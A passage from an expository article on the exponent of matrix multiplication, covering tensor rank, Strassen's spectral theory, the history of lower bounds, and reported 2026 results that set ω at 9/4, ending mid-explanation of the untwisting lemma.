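# The 9/4 lower bound for matrix multiplication (OpenAI, November 2026)

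## Matrix multiplication, its exponent and the rank of tensors

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and matrix multiplication is the standard rule for combining two such tables into a third. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω (omega), measures how fast the work must grow with the size of the tables. It is the smallest power such that some method multiplies two n by n matrices in about n^ω arithmetic operations, up to arbitrarily small extra powers. Mathematicians have known since 1969 that ω is at most 2.81, and over the following decades they lowered this upper bound to about 2.371. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) summarizes this history. In October 2026 the upper bound fell to 9/4. On 24 November the AI company OpenAI released a proof, produced by one of its internal models, that ω cannot be lower than 9/4. Together the two results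 give ω = 9/4 over every field, meaning any system of numbers with the four operations of arithmetic, such as the real or the complex numbers, as *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) notes.

Write x and y for two n by n matrices and z for their product. The entry of z in row i and column j is

zᵢⱼ = xᵢ₁y₁ⱼ + xᵢ₂y₂ⱼ + … + xᵢₙyₙⱼ.

The textbook method computes entry (i, j) of z by multiplying each number in row i of x by the corresponding number in column j of y and adding the results. Each entry takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions. Since z has n² entries, the method uses n³ multiplications and n²(n − 1) additions in total (Bläser, *Fast Matrix Multiplication*, 2013), so ω is at most 3.

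A claim about all possible methods needs a definition of a method. The usual one is the arithmetic circuit, a list of steps called gates. Each gate adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two quantities, which can be inputs, fixed constants or results of earlier gates. The size of the circuit is its number of gates, which does not account for memory, rounding errors or the work of finding the circuit. A different circuit may be used for each n.

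The exponent ω is at least 2 because of the size of the output. The n² entries of z are all different expressions, and none of them is an input. Each gate computes only one expression, so every circuit that computes z has at least n² gates.

Theorists often count only non-scalar gates, the multiplications and divisions that are not by a fixed constant, and ignore additions. This gives the same value of ω, for a reason explained below, even though an addition takes about as long as a multiplication on today's chips. The lower bound of n² also still holds. Following a theorem of Volker Strassen, Bläser shows that over an infinite field, any circuit for matrix multiplication with r non-scalar gates can be rebuilt with r products and no divisions. Each product multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, and every output is a weighted sum of the r products. Such sums span at most r dimensions,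 and the n² outputs are linearly independent, so r is at least n².

### Seven products instead of eight

The textbook method for multiplying two 2 by 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), Strassen set out to prove that no method could use fewer, but after some time without a proof he found that seven are enough. The seven products and the entries of the answer that use them are listed below.

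| Product | Entries of z in which it appears |
|---|---|
| m₁ = (x₁₁ + x₂₂)(y₁₁ + y₂₂) | + in z₁₁, + in z₂₂ |
| m₂ = (x₂₁ + x₂₂) y₁₁ | + in z₂₁, − in z₂₂ |
| m₃ = x₁₁ (y₁₂ − y₂₂) | + in z₁₂, + in z₂₂ |
| m₄ = x₂₂ (y₂₁ − y₁₁) | + in z₁₁, + in z₂₁ |
| m₅ = (x₁₁ + x₁₂) y₂₂ | − in z₁₁, + in z₁₂ |
| m₆ = (x₂₁ − x₁₁)(y₁₁ + y₁₂) | + in z₂₂ |
| m₇ = (x₁₂ − x₂₂)(y₂₁ + y₂₂) | + in z₁₁ |

For example, the entry z₁₂ is m₃ + m₅. This expands to x₁₁y₁₂ − x₁₁y₂₂ + x₁₁y₂₂ + x₁₂y₂₂, and the two middle terms cancel.

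The formulas use one fewer multiplication than the textbook method but 14 more additions (18 instead of 4). They save work on large matrices because they can be applied recursively. In every product the x factor stands to the left of the y factor, so the formulas remain true when the entries are themselves matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. To multiply two matrices of size n = 2^ℓ, we cut each into four blocks of half the size, apply the seven formulas to the blocks, and compute each of the seven block products in the same way until the blocks are single numbers. Each step replaces one product with seven products of half the size, where the textbook method needs eight. Bläser counts 7^ℓ multiplications and 6(7^ℓ − 4^ℓ) additions and subtractions for the whole recursion. In terms of n, the number of multiplications is n^(log₂7), or about n^2.81.

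For n = 1024, Strassen's method uses about 282 million multiplications and the textbook method about 1,074 million. The totals are much closer when additions are counted, at 1.97 billion and 2.15 billion operations, but each further doubling of n multiplies Strassen's total by about 7 and the textbook total by about 8. *Gaussian Elimination is not Optimal* (Strassen, 1969) reduces the total somewhat by switching to the textbook method once the blocks have about 16 to 32 rows. This version needs fewer than 4.7 · n^(log₂7) operations, compared with about 2n³ for the textbook method. The paper also gives methods with the same exponent for inverting a matrix, computing a determinant and solving a system of linear equations, which is usually done by Gaussian elimination.

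The same argument works for matrices of any fixed size. Suppose a scheme multiplies q by q matrices with r products, each of a weighted sum of x entries with a weighted sum of y entries. Applied to blocks, the scheme uses r smaller multiplications and a fixed number of block additions, each of which takes only as many operations as the block has entries. Since r is larger than q², the work of the multiplications grows faster than that of the additions as the recursion deepens, and the total is proportional to n^(log_q r). The additions affect only the constant factor, so they can be ignored when finding the exponent. Any such scheme therefore proves that ω ≤ log_q r. Strassen's scheme does this with seven products for q = 2, and another, in Bläser's survey, multiplies 70 by 70 matrices with 143,640 products and gives ω ≤ 2.80.

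The computer scientist Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine that he wanted the exponent to be 2 "because it's beautiful". In the same article, Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who held the record for the upper bound at the time, recalled asking Strassen whether 2 was within reach. He answered "no" five times in a row.

### The tensor of matrix multiplication

A tensor is a multi-dimensional array of numbers, and its index directions are called legs. The tensor of n by n matrix multiplication records which products of an x entry and a y entry contribute to each output entry. It has three legs, one each for the entries of x, y and the output, and each leg has n² positions. Each cell holds the coefficient of the product of one x entry and one y entry in one output entry.

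These coefficients are all 0 or 1. Positions on the x leg have labels (i, j), those on the y leg (j′, k), and those on the output leg (k′, i′), with the column of the output written before its row. A cell holds a 1 exactly when i = i′, j = j′ and k = k′. The x and y legs therefore share the index j, the y and output legs share k, and the output and x legs share i, which can be drawn as a triangle with the legs at its corners and a shared index along each side. For n = 2 the array has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, and eight of them hold a 1, one for each multiplication in the textbook method.

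The triangle shows a symmetry that is hard to see in the original problem. Zhou describes the same array as the table of coefficients of tr(ABC), the sum of the diagonal entries of the product of three matrices. Since tr(ABC) = tr(BCA) = tr(CAB), the inputs and the output play the same role.

A tensor is simple if there are three lists of numbers u, v and w, one for each leg, such that the cell at position (a, b, c) holds u_a · v_b · w_c. The rank of a tensor is the least number of simple tensors that add up to it. Each simple tensor corresponds to one multiplication in a circuit. The list u gives a weighted sum of x entries and v a weighted sum of y entries. The circuit multiplies the two sums, and w gives the weight with which the product is added to each output. For example, the row for m₃ in Strassen's table is the simple tensor in which u is 1 at x₁₁, v is 1 at y₁₂ and −1 at y₂₂, w is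 1 at z₁₂ and z₂₂, and all other entries of the lists are 0. The seven rows add up to the tensor of 2 by 2 matrix multiplication, which shows that its rank is at most 7, and the rank is in fact exactly 7.

Rank can differ from the minimum number of non-scalar gates, because a gate may multiply two sums that each contain both x entries and y entries. The useful part of such a product is the sum of two products, each multiplying a sum of x entries by a sum of y entries. The rank is therefore at least the minimum number of non-scalar gates and at most twice that number. A factor of 2 does not change the exponent, so both measures give the same ω. Border rank, a variant of rank that allows vanishingly small errors, also gives the same ω.

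The tensor counterpart of the recursion is the Kronecker product. It pairs up the legs of two tensors, so each pair of cells, one from each tensor, gives a cell holding the product of their numbers. The Kronecker product of the tensors for q by q and s by s matrices is the tensor for qs by qs matrices. This matches the block method, with one index for the block and another for the position inside it. Because the Kronecker product of simple tensors is simple, the rank of a Kronecker product is at most the product of the ranks. The rank can also be smaller than that. Multiplying 2 by 2 matrices takes at least seven products, but for large Kronecker powers of the same tensor there are methods that use fewer products than Strassen's.

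The asymptotic rank of a tensor T measures its rank per copy when the number of copies is large. It is the limit, as N grows, of the N-th root of the rank of the Kronecker product of N copies of T. For n by n matrix multiplication, this product is the tensor for multiplying matrices of size n^N. By the definition of ω, its rank is about (n^N)^ω = (n^ω)^N, apart from factors whose N-th root tends to 1. The asymptotic rank is therefore n^ω for every n ≥ 2. For 2 by 2 matrices it is 2^ω, so finding the exponent for matrices of all sizes is equivalent to finding the asymptotic rank of one array with 64 cells.

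Lower bounds on tensor rank are harder to prove than upper bounds, which can be proved by giving a list of products. The oldest tool for proving lower bounds is flattening, which turns a tensor into a matrix by grouping its legs into two sets, one to label the rows and the other to label the columns. The rank of this matrix is easy to compute. A simple tensor flattens to a matrix of rank 1, so a sum of r simple tensors flattens to a matrix of rank at most r. The flattening rank is therefore a lower bound on tensor rank. It is also multiplicative under Kronecker products, so it is a lower bound on asymptotic rank too.

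For matrix multiplication, let the x leg label the rows and the other two legs the columns, which gives n² rows and n⁴ columns. For each k, row (i, j) has a 1 in the column labelled (j, k), (k, i). This label determines both i and j, so no column has a 1 in two different rows. The rows are also nonzero, so they are linearly independent and the flattening rank is n². Comparing this with n^ω again gives ω ≥ 2. By symmetry, the other two flattenings give the same result. A matrix with n² rows cannot have rank above n², so flattening this tensor cannot give a better bound. The general lower bounds proved before 2026 improved only the constant in front of n².

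### Spectral points and prices

*Asymptotic Spectra* (2026), by Wigderson and Zuiddam, credits Strassen with a theory, set out in three papers between 1986 and 1991, that grew from the attempt to understand the best possible algorithm for matrix multiplication. The theory starts with a way to compare tensors. A tensor S is a restriction of a tensor T if applying a linear map to each leg of T gives S. Any algorithm for T can then be used to compute S by taking weighted sums of the inputs beforehand and of the outputs afterwards, and these sums do not count toward the complexity.

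The standard for such comparisons is the diagonal tensor of size r. It has r positions on each leg, with a 1 in every cell whose three positions are equal and a 0 in every other cell. It represents r separate multiplications of two numbers. The rank of T is the smallest r such that T is a restriction of the diagonal tensor of size r. In these terms, Strassen's algorithm consists of three linear maps that turn the diagonal tensor of size 7 into the tensor of 2 by 2 matrix multiplication.

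A spectral point is a consistent way of giving every tensor a number that respects sums, products and restrictions. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, state Strassen's definition in full. A spectral point φ gives each tensor T a number φ(T) ≥ 0 such that:

- the diagonal tensor of size 1 has the value 1;
- two tensors placed in separate blocks of a larger array, with zeros elsewhere, have together the sum of their values;
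- the Kronecker product of two tensors has the product of their values;
- if S is a restriction of T, then φ(S) ≤ φ(T).

The first two conditions imply that the diagonal tensor of size r has value r. The three flattening ranks, one for each choice of the leg that labels the rows, satisfy all four conditions and are the simplest spectral points.

Neither rank nor asymptotic rank is a spectral point, because they break the product rule. The triangle is the Kronecker product of its three sides. Each side is a wire, the tensor in which two legs share one index, here with two possible values, and the third leg has a single position. Vrana and Zuiddam (2026) point out in *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* that each wire has asymptotic rank 2, but the product of the three has asymptotic rank below 8, the value the product rule would give. Fast matrix multiplication is possible because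 of this difference.

It follows directly from the definition that every spectral point φ gives a lower bound on asymptotic rank. If the N-th power of T has rank r, it is a restriction of the diagonal tensor of size r, so φ(T)^N ≤ r, and φ(T) is at most the N-th root of r. As N grows, this root tends to the asymptotic rank of T. By Strassen's duality theorem, a much deeper result, the asymptotic rank of T equals the largest value that any spectral point gives to T. The theorem also shows that, for any two tensors S and T, a large power of S is a restriction of the same power of T, with negligible overhead, exactly when φ(S) ≤ φ(T) for every spectral point φ.

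Wigderson and Zuiddam call Strassen's theorem a vast generalisation of linear programming duality. In linear programming, the least cost of meeting a set of demands equals the largest total value those demands can have under prices at which no activity makes a profit. Strassen's theorem similarly turns the search for the most efficient algorithm, which is a minimisation over methods, into a maximisation over spectral points.

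The word "price" is also the convenient one for tensors. The price of a tensor at a spectral point φ is the base-2 logarithm of φ(T), so that prices add up where values multiply. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the prices of the three wires of the triangle. The tensor of 2 by 2 matrix multiplication then has the price p₁ + p₂ + p₃, one term for each shared index, and for n by n matrices the price is log₂n times as much. Its asymptotic rank is 2^ω, so the duality theorem becomes

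ω = the largest value of p₁ + p₂ + p₃ over all spectral points.

Each wire is a nonzero restriction of the diagonal tensor of size 2, so every spectral point takes a value between 1 and 2 on it. The base-2 logarithms of these values for the three wires, p₁, p₂ and p₃, therefore lie between 0 and 1. If all three were 1 at some spectral point, their sum would be 3 and the textbook method would have the best possible exponent. Strassen's algorithm rules that out because it shows that the triangle is a restriction of the diagonal tensor of size 7, so p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ log₂7 at every spectral point. The flattening ranks are spectral points at the low end, where the sum is 2. With the x leg as rows, for example, the two wires that touch x flatten to matrices of rank 2, so each has logarithm 1. The wire between y and the output lies entirely on the column side and flattens to a matrix of rank 1, so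 its logarithm is 0.

Strassen proved that the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ takes every value from 2 up to ω, so determining ω means finding the upper end of this interval. The theorem guarantees that some spectral point attains this upper end but does not show how to construct it. As late as 2 November 2026, Vrana and Zuiddam wrote that ω would be 2 if the families of spectral points constructed by then were the only ones.

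Upper and lower bounds on ω thus require very different arguments. An upper bound must limit p₁ + p₂ + p₃ at every spectral point, including those nobody has described. This is possible because every spectral point obeys the four conditions, so each new restriction between tensors gives an inequality that all spectral points satisfy. Amanov and colleagues derive ω ≤ 9/4 by combining such inequalities. A lower bound needs only one spectral point. If p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = s at that point, then ω ≥ s, and no algorithm has an exponent below s. But three numbers with a large sum do not by themselves define a spectral point. As Zhou stresses, one needs compatible values for arbitrary tensors, and a single restriction from one tensor to another with a larger value rules out the whole assignment.

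## 1969 to 2025: lower bounds that stayed at a constant times n²

While the upper bound on ω fell over the decades, the lower bound stayed at 2 until November 2026. Mathematicians did prove better lower bounds on the number of products, and by 2012 they had reached about 3n². Improvements of this kind have no effect on the exponent. If every method for n by n matrices needs at least c · n² products, where c is a constant, then the exponent that this supports at size n is

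logₙ(c · n²) = 2 + (log c)/(log n),

and the last term tends to 0 as n grows. With c = 3 the right-hand side is about 2.16 for n = 1,000 and 2.08 for n = 1,000,000. To show that ω is above 2, a lower bound has to exceed n² by a factor that itself grows like a power of n.

A strong lower bound for one small size does not imply an equally strong bound for larger sizes either. Multiplying 2 by 2 matrices requires seven products, which is 7/4 of n², but the rank of a Kronecker product can be less than the product of the ranks, so this excess over n² may disappear at larger sizes.

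### The substitution method

The substitution method can go beyond the n² that flattening gives for matrix multiplication. It replaces one variable with a weighted sum of the others, chosen so that one product becomes zero, and then does the same to the smaller problem that remains. Bläser's survey of fast matrix multiplication applies it to two polynomials, a₀ + a₁X and b₀ + b₁X, when only the first two coefficients of their product matter. The outputs are a₀b₀ and a₀b₁ + a₁b₀. Flattening shows that at least two products are necessary, and substitution raises this to three:

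1. The second output depends on a₁, so some product has a factor αa₀ + βa₁ with β ≠ 0. Setting a₁ = −(α/β)a₀ makes this product zero.
2. The second output is now a₀b₁ plus a multiple of a₀b₀, so it still depends on b₁. Setting b₁ to a suitable multiple of b₀ makes another product zero.
3. The first output, a₀b₀, has not changed, and it needs at least one product.

The method also shows that seven products are the minimum for 2 by 2 matrices. Winograd first proved this over the rational numbers, and Hopcroft and Kerr over the field with two elements. *Automated Lower Bounds for Bilinear Complexity over Finite Fields* (Wang, 2026) uses the two-element case as a worked example.

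The argument starts with matrices x whose top row is (0, a) and bottom row is (a, b). Multiplying such an x by one column of y is the polynomial problem above, with a and b in place of a₀ and a₁. For two columns, one substitution per column removes two products in total and leaves four linearly independent outputs, so multiplying such an x by two columns takes at least six products.

Now let x be any 2 by 2 matrix, and consider one product in a scheme that multiplies x by y. Its x factor is a weighted sum of the four entries of x, and setting this sum to zero removes the product. Multiplying x by invertible matrices on the left and right only changes how the inputs and outputs are expressed. After such a change, the remaining x are either all matrices with a zero in the top left corner or all symmetric matrices. Both families contain the special matrices, so each needs at least six products,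 and the full problem needs at least seven. This argument works over any field.

Each substitution uses up a variable, which limits the bound that the method can prove for larger matrices. Landsberg and Michałek (2016), in *A 2n² − log(n) − 1 lower bound for the border rank of matrix multiplication*, note that for a tensor with m positions on each leg, substitution can prove a bound of at most 3m − 3. For matrix multiplication, m is n², so the limit is 3n² − 3.

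The number of cases is already a problem for 3 by 3 matrices. Bläser proved in 2003 that multiplying them takes at least 19 products, and the best known scheme, by Laderman, uses 23. Wang raised the lower bound to 20, but only over the two-element field, with a program that works through all subspaces of 3 by 3 matrices up to symmetry. The search takes about 40 minutes on a laptop, but there are still too many cases for 4 by 4 matrices.

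### Border rank and larger matrices

The polynomial problem needs three products for an exact answer, but two are enough for an approximate one. For a small number ε ≠ 0, the two products are a₀b₀ and (a₀ + εa₁)(b₀ + εb₁). The first product is the first output. Subtracting it from the second product and dividing by ε gives a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + εa₁b₁, which is the second output plus an error of εa₁b₁. Choosing a smaller ε makes this error as small as needed.

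The border rank of a tensor is the smallest r such that tensors of rank at most r approximate it as closely as one likes. The polynomial problem has border rank 2 and rank 3. Border rank is never larger than rank, so a lower bound on border rank is stronger than the same bound on rank. Both give the same exponent because removing the approximation error from a Kronecker product of N tensors multiplies the rank bound by only a polynomial in N, whose N-th root tends to 1.

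Most lower bounds on border rank use ordinary matrices. Let L be a linear map that takes tensors to matrices and takes every simple tensor to a matrix of rank at most q. Then L takes a sum of r simple tensors to a matrix of rank at most rq. The same holds for a limit of such sums, because matrix rank cannot increase in the limit. The border rank of a tensor T is therefore at least the rank of L(T) divided by q. Flattening is the case q = 1. Improving on the flattening bound requires a larger matrix whose rank is more than q times that of the flattening.

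Strassen found such a matrix in 1983. Restrict x to the combinations of three fixed n by n matrices. The tensor then has only three layers X₀, X₁ and X₂, each an ordinary matrix with n² rows and n² columns. Landsberg (2012), in *New lower bounds for the rank of matrix multiplication*, arranges them in blocks like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −X₂ | X₁ |
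| Row 2 | −X₁ | X₀ | 0 |
| Row 3 | −X₂ | 0 | X₀ |

For a simple tensor, the three layers are multiples of a single matrix of rank 1, and the block matrix has rank at most 2. Since the block matrix has 3n² rows, the best bound it can give is 3n²/2. It reaches this bound when it has full rank, which for X₀ = 1 (the identity matrix) means that X₁X₂ − X₂X₁ is invertible. For matrix multiplication, it is enough that ab − ba is invertible for some n by n matrices a and b, and such matrices exist for every n ≥ 2. The border rank is therefore at least 3n²/2. Lickteig improved this to 3n²/2 + n/2 − 1 in 1985, and the general bound then did not improve for more than 25 years.

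Landsberg and Ottaviani (2011), in *New lower bounds for the border rank of matrix multiplication*, extended the construction to 2p + 1 layers, where p can be any whole number from 1 to n − 1. Their matrix has one block column for each choice of p layers and one block row for each choice of p + 1 layers. A block is nonzero only if the choice for its row consists of the choice for its column and one further layer. It then holds that further layer, with a plus or minus sign. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b objects out of a. A simple tensor gives a matrix of rank C(2p, p), and the full matrix has C(2p + 1, p) · n² rows. The quotient is

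(2p + 1)/(p + 1) · n²,

which is 3n²/2 for p = 1, 5n²/3 for p = 2, and 2n² − n for p = n − 1. The difficult part is to show that the matrix really has full rank. For this, Landsberg and Ottaviani in effect restrict x to matrices whose entry in row i and column j depends only on i + j, which leaves 2n − 1 free values, one for each layer. For 3 by 3 matrices the large matrix has 90 rows and a simple tensor gives rank 6, so the border rank is at least 15.

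The factor (2p + 1)/(p + 1) is less than 2 for every p, so these matrices, which specialists call Koszul flattenings, cannot reach 2n² by themselves. *Bad and good news for Strassen's laser method* (2020) still ranks them as the best general technique for border rank. Landsberg and Michałek combined them with substitution. They first set k suitable entries of x to zero, which lowers the border rank by at least k, and then apply a Koszul flattening to what remains. This gives

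2n² − ⌈log₂n⌉ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 1,000 the bound rises from 1,999,000 to 1,999,989. They wrote that no existing technique appeared able to prove a bound of 2n². The same combination can pass twice the side length for tensors built for the purpose: *Towards finding hay in a haystack* (2019) gives explicit tensors with m positions on each leg and border rank above 2.02m.

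Most later gains for matrix multiplication were for matrices of special shapes. *New lower bounds for matrix multiplication and the 3x3 determinant* (2019) raises the bound for multiplying a 2 by n matrix by an n by n matrix from n² + 1 to n² + 1.32n + 1 when n ≥ 25. A new test for border rank in *Border rank lower bounds beyond weak border apolarity* (2026) recovers the best known bound for 3 by 3 matrices but does not improve it.

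### Exact rank: from 2n² to 3n²

The bounds for exact rank are higher by up to n². Brockett and Dobkin proved 2n² − 1 over every field in 1978, and Bshouty reached about 5n²/2 over the two-element field in 1989. *A 5/2n²-lower bound for the rank of n×n-matrix multiplication over arbitrary fields* (Bläser, 1999) proved that the rank is at least 5n²/2 − 3n over any field.

Bläser's proof adds almost n² to Strassen's 3n²/2. Take a scheme with r products. Among their x factors there must be n² linearly independent ones, since otherwise some nonzero matrix x would make every product zero. The proof chooses the three matrices for Strassen's argument so that most of these n² factors vanish on all of them. Strassen's condition holds if three polynomials, each of degree n, are nonzero. A nonzero polynomial of degree d contains a term with at most d variables, so setting all the other variables to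 zero leaves a nonzero polynomial. One can therefore meet the condition with matrices on which all but 3n of the n² independent factors vanish. The corresponding n² − 3n products are zero when x is a linear combination of the three matrices. The remaining products must compute the matrix product for every such x, and by Strassen's bound there are at least 3n²/2 of them.

This result bounds the rank, and the number of non-scalar gates can be as low as half the rank, so it implies a lower bound of only about 5n²/4 non-scalar gates. Bläser later proved that 5n²/2 − 3n is also a lower bound for non-scalar gates, again over every field, in *Beyond the Alder-Strassen bound* (2005).

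*Lower Bounds for Matrix Product* (Shpilka, 2003) improved the leading constant to 3 over the two-element field, using an argument from the theory of error-correcting codes. For each matrix x, the values of the x factors in the r products form a word of r zeros and ones. If x is invertible, at least n² of these digits are 1, because xy takes 2^(n²) different values as y varies and only the products whose x factor is 1 contribute to xy.

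Shpilka then chooses about n^(1/3) matrices whose pairwise differences are all invertible. Any two of their words differ in at least n² places. As in Bläser's proof, the matrices can be chosen so that nearly n² of the factors vanish on all of them, which means the words differ only in the remaining positions. In a large set of binary words, some pair agrees in nearly half of all positions, so there must be at least about 2n² remaining positions for every pair to differ in n² of them. Adding the n² factors that vanish gives a bound of 3n² minus a term of order n^(5/3). Shpilka proves the same bound for non-scalar gates.

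In a field with p elements, agreement is guaranteed in only about 1/p of the positions, so the argument is weaker. Shpilka combined it with Bläser's method to obtain a leading constant of 5/2 + 3/(2(p³ − 1)) for rank, which is about 2.56 for p = 3 and approaches 5/2 as p grows.

Landsberg reached the constant 3 over the complex numbers by putting Koszul flattenings in place of Strassen's block matrix in Bläser's proof. For every p up to n − 1, the rank is at least

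(3 − 1/(p + 1)) n² − (1 + 2p · C(2p, p − 1)) n.

The case p = 1 is Bläser's bound. A larger p brings the first constant closer to 3, but the subtracted term grows quickly, so the formula beats Bläser's only for n above 84. For n = 1,000 the best choice is p = 3, which gives 2,659,000 products compared with Bläser's 2,497,000. Letting p grow slowly with n gives 3n² minus lower-order terms. Landsberg's preprint contained a mistake in the subtracted term, which a paper by Alex Massarenti and Emanuele Raviolo repeated before anyone noticed. Their own contribution, in *On the rank of n×n matrix multiplication* (2012), was correct. It makes the subtracted term smaller and leaves the leading constant at 3.

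### Restricted circuits

Two results from the early 2000s go beyond a constant times n², but only for restricted kinds of circuit. Ran Raz proved that a circuit over the complex numbers whose constants are bounded in size needs at least a constant times n² log n gates. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2024), in *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication*, list this among the few unconditional lower bounds for the problem. Raz and Shpilka showed that circuits with a bounded number of layers need more than any constant times n² gates. Their bound does not apply to the best known circuits, which have at least about log n layers.

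The bound on the constants matters because arguments of this type measure how much a circuit can increase a quantity such as a determinant. In the simplest case, the circuit only forms weighted sums, and each gate adds two earlier results with weights of absolute value at most 1. Each gate can then at most double the largest determinant that can be formed from the results so far, so a linear map that produces a determinant of size V needs at least log₂V gates. With unlimited constants, one gate could multiply the determinant by any factor, and the argument would give no useful lower bound.

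Even for unrestricted circuits, a lower bound of n² log n would not show that the exponent is greater than 2, because n² log n equals n raised to the power 2 + (log log n)/(log n), and the second term tends to 0 as n grows.

### A barrier for rank methods

The border rank bounds above all use some linear rule L that turns tensors into matrices. Efremenko, Garg and colleagues (2017), in *Barriers for Rank Methods in Arithmetic Complexity*, proved that no such rule can do much better. If a tensor has three legs with m positions each, the bound from any L is at most 8m, however large the matrices are. For matrix multiplication this is 8n². The theorem needs no unproved assumption and holds for every field with enough elements. In outline, the proof has four steps:

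1. Apply L to the simple tensor with lists u, v and w. Every entry of the resulting matrix is a sum of terms that each contain one number from u, one from v and one from w. Whatever the numbers are, the matrix has rank at most q.
2. A matrix of rank q is a sum of q terms, each a column times a row. Here the columns and rows depend on u, v and w. By allowing 8q terms instead of q, one can ensure that the dependence is polynomial and that in each term every list appears either only in the column or only in the row.
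3. Three lists are now divided between a column and a row, so one of the two contains at most one list. That column or row is a weighted sum of at most m fixed vectors, with the numbers in the list as weights.
4. The 8q terms together use at most 8qm fixed vectors. These do not depend on u, v and w, so they serve for all simple tensors at once and, since L is linear, for all sums of simple tensors. L(T) therefore has rank at most 8qm for every tensor T, and dividing by q gives 8m.

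The ceiling comes from the method, since most tensors of this size have rank about m²/3. But it is hard to prove that a particular tensor has high rank. In 2017 the best lower bound for any explicit family of three-legged tensors was about 3m. A proof that ω is above 2 would have given the first bound that grew faster than a constant times m, because the matrix multiplication tensor is explicit and its rank would then grow like m^(ω/2).

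*More barriers for rank methods, via a "numeric to symbolic" transfer* (2019) extends the result to methods that try to derive rank bounds for higher-order tensors from rank bounds for lower-order tensors, rather than for matrices. These theorems do not cover the substitution steps in the proofs of Bläser and Landsberg, but those steps cannot give a lower bound above about 3n².

### The expectation that ω = 2

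No known lower bound ruled out an exponent of 2, and many researchers expected that to be the true value, as Maier (2026) recalls in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Landsberg and Ottaviani described this in 2011 as a conjecture of the computer science community. Umans, who wanted the exponent to be 2 for its beauty, told Quanta Magazine that on this question "it's hard to distinguish scientific thinking from wishful thinking."

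The history of the upper bound gave researchers some reason to doubt that a pause in progress meant they had reached the final answer. According to Bläser's survey, Arnold Schönhage, who held the record around 1980, recalled that quite a few researchers once conjectured ω = 2.5 because a series of improvements had come close to that value. Coppersmith and Winograd then proved an upper bound below 2.5.

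After 1986 every new record used the laser method, which derives matrix multiplication algorithms from another tensor that is easy to compute. By the 2020s several papers had shown that this method and many generalisations of it could not reach an exponent of 2 from the tensors in use. Alman and Vassilevska Williams stressed that these limits apply only to those tensors. For the smallest tensor in the family that held the records, the known limits did not exclude an exponent of 2.239. One could therefore believe that progress on algorithms had stalled because no one had found a better starting tensor. Landsberg and Michałek were more guarded in 2016, when they saw no viable path to an exponent below 2.3 and no technique for proving a border rank lower bound of 2n².

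Strassen's asymptotic rank conjecture gave a more structural reason to expect 2. Under the conjecture, every tight tensor with m positions on each leg has asymptotic rank at most m, which is the lowest value that flattening allows when the flattenings have full rank. A tensor is tight if, after a suitable change of coordinates on each leg, one can label the positions on each leg with different integers so that the three labels of every nonzero cell sum to 0.

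The matrix multiplication tensor is tight because its nonzero cells are at positions (i, j), (j, k) and (k, i), and the labels i + nj, n²k − nj and −n²k − i add up to 0. For 2 by 2 matrices, m is 4 and the asymptotic rank is 2^ω, so the conjecture gives 2^ω ≤ 4 and hence ω = 2.

Some tensors behave as the conjecture predicts. The polynomial problem from the start of this section has two positions on each leg and rank 3, but its border rank is 2, so its asymptotic rank is also 2. Coppersmith and Winograd showed that the tensors behind their algorithm have the lowest asymptotic rank their size permits. Strassen nevertheless doubted the consequence for matrix multiplication, as his answer to Vassilevska Williams shows. The theorem of November 2026 refutes the conjecture.

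## September and October 2026: the upper bound falls to 9/4

In August 2026 the best upper bound on ω was 2.371177. Emilien Dupont and colleagues had obtained it by the laser method, with help from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve programs. The laser method starts with a tensor that can be computed with few multiplications and contains many small, overlapping matrix products. It deletes parts of the tensor until the remaining products no longer overlap. As Li recounts, every record after 1990 started from the tensors with which Coppersmith and Winograd had reached 2.3755. Each took a more elaborate analysis, and together they lowered the bound by less than 0.005. Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall had also proved that a broad generalisation of the method could not get below 2.3078 from these tensors.

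OpenAI then released three preprints. The first two are dated 24 September 2026. One slightly improved the laser method's bound, and the other proved that ω is below 2.258 over the complex numbers. The third, dated 2 October, proved that ω is at most 9/4, also over the complex numbers. OpenAI released it on 6 October with a proof in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

### Lining up blocks that share a leg

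A tensor that Strassen used for the first version of the laser method shows what had limited the older work. Its inputs are two numbers, x₀ and y₀, and two lists, x₁, …, x_q and y₁, …, y_q. Its outputs are the q sums x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀. Computing these directly takes 2q products. If a small error is allowed, q + 1 products are enough. One is x₀y₀, and the other q are (x₀ + εxᵢ)(y₀ + εyᵢ). Subtracting x₀y₀ from each of these q products and dividing by ε approximates the sums.

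The next step is to take the Kronecker product of 2N copies of this tensor and keep only the blocks that use the half x₀yᵢ exactly N times and the half xᵢy₀ exactly N times. There are about 4^N such blocks. Each one multiplies a column of q^N numbers by a row of q^N numbers, and all of them add their results into the same outputs. Together they resemble one large matrix multiplication, which is also a sum of column-by-row products, but they differ in how the outputs are indexed. The position of an output here has 2N parts, and which of them come from x varies from block to block, whereas in a matrix product the row number always comes from x and the column number from y.

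The laser method avoids this conflict by discarding blocks until the remaining ones share nothing. For Strassen's tensor it gives 4q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³, and the best choice, q = 5, yields ω < 2.48. If one could line up the blocks instead, the inequality would be (2q)^ω ≤ (q + 1)³. At q = 3 this gives ω < 2.3212, well below the August 2026 record, using a tensor that Strassen studied in the 1980s.

In the spring of 2026, Li conjectured that one can always line such blocks up in the limit of large Kronecker powers. He tried several times to prove it, ran computer experiments and consulted AI models, but did not succeed. The second and third OpenAI preprints contain the proof. Li calls the result the untwisting lemma and considers it the preprints' main conceptual advance, more so than the exponents.

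The lemma concerns a tensor S made of m blocks that share one leg and have separate parts of the other two. Every block is a copy of the same tensor T, possibly with different coordinates on the shared leg. The lemma says that, for large Kronecker powers, S is at least as useful as T combined with a wire that has m values and joins the other two legs. Amanov and colleagues prove it along these lines:

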